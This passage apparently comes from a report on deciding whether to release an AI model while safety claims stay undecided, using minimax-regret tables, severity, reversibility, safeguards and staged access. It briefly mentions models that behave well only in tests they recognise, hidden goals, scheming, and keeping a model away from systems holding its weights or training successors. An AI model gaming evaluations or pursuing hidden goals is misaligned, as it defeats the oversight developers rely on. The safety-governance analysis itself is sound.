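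One way to decide under ambiguity is to choose the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is its expected cost minus that of the best option for the same value of p. The table applies this rule to the earlier example with L at 1,000, assuming p could be anywhere from 0.1% to 5%.

| Option | Expected cost if p is 0.1% | Expected cost if p is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
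| Release to everyone | 1.0 | 50 | 49 |
| Block | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.65 |
| Restricted release | 0.35 | 2.8 | 1.85 |

Blocking has the lowest maximum regret, so it is the best choice under this method. If evidence brought the upper limit for p below about 2.6%, restricted release would be the best choice instead. A developer can therefore change the result by ruling out the highest values of p, even if the claim remains undecided.

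The method does not account for which values are more plausible. Someone who thought the low values much more likely, and whose average across the range was therefore 0.5%, would choose restricted release even with the wider range. The choice of method can affect the decision, as *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) points out about medical treatment, so whoever runs the gate should choose the method before seeing the results.

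*Producing Policy Recommendations* also considers experiments that may not represent the setting where people will use their results. If the possible gap between the two is wide enough, the rule that minimises regret ignores the experiment completely. This may apply to a model that behaves well in tests it can recognise, and the developer would then have to decide about claim D without using those test results.

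The calculation is least useful when L is enormous. If L were a billion times B, release would require p to be below about one in a billion, which no test could show. The formula would then block every model, however weak, for which anyone could imagine a route to catastrophe. To avoid this, people need a specific account of how the model could cause the harm, and some evidence that it can carry out each step.

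### Which claims favour which answer

Severity has the largest effect, because the threshold for release falls roughly in proportion to L. An undecided claim about rude answers and one about biological weapons should not lead to the same decision, even if p is the same for both.

Reversibility reduces L. If monitoring would reveal a problem within days and the developer could then withdraw the model, the loss might be 20 instead of 1,000. With p at 0.5%, full release would then have an expected loss of 0.1, the lowest of the options. But the developer has to show that it would notice the harm in time, and someone should check that claim too.

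The reason a result is missing affects both p and developers' incentives to run future tests. If a developer could have tested for C but reports nothing, reviewers should suspect that it is hiding a bad result, as in the disclosure example. A soft pass would also show other developers that they can skip the test. If the result is missing because an outside evaluator's server crashed, neither concern applies. Extending the deadline is then fairer, although it does not make the model safer.

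A substitute safeguard makes restricted release possible only if it removes enough of the danger. In the worked example, restricted release is better than blocking only if the safeguard leaves less than about 14% of the expected loss. The developer therefore needs good evidence about the safeguard, even if it has little evidence about the model's ability.

The safeguard also has to be in place wherever people use the model. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* examined a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model could not cause severe harm through scheming when used within the company. Customers do not get the company's internal oversight with the model, so that argument would not support releasing it to them.

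| Situation | Answer the costs favour |
|---|---|
| A cheap check could settle the claim | Hold the release until somebody has run the check |
| The possible harm is small, and the developer could notice it and withdraw the model quickly | Soft pass, with monitoring |
| The possible harm is severe, and a verified safeguard prevents most of it | Restricted release |
| The possible harm is severe, and no verified safeguard exists | Block, unless there is strong evidence that p is very low |
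| The developer could have run the test but did not | Block until it does |

While a claim is undecided, a gate can block some uses of a model and allow others. *TRW* (2026), a design for systems that plan from a model of the world, has a gate that can let a claim support a small, reversible trial even if the claim is not good enough to authorise a step with serious consequences. Similarly, while claim C is undecided, the chat model's developer could restrict only questions about pathogens.

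Claim D is harder to fit into this approach, but the developer can still reduce L by keeping the model away from systems where almost any hidden goal could cause serious damage, such as those that store the model's weights or train its successors. While D is undecided, the developer could allow low-stakes uses under monitoring and withhold more dangerous access until it has better evidence.
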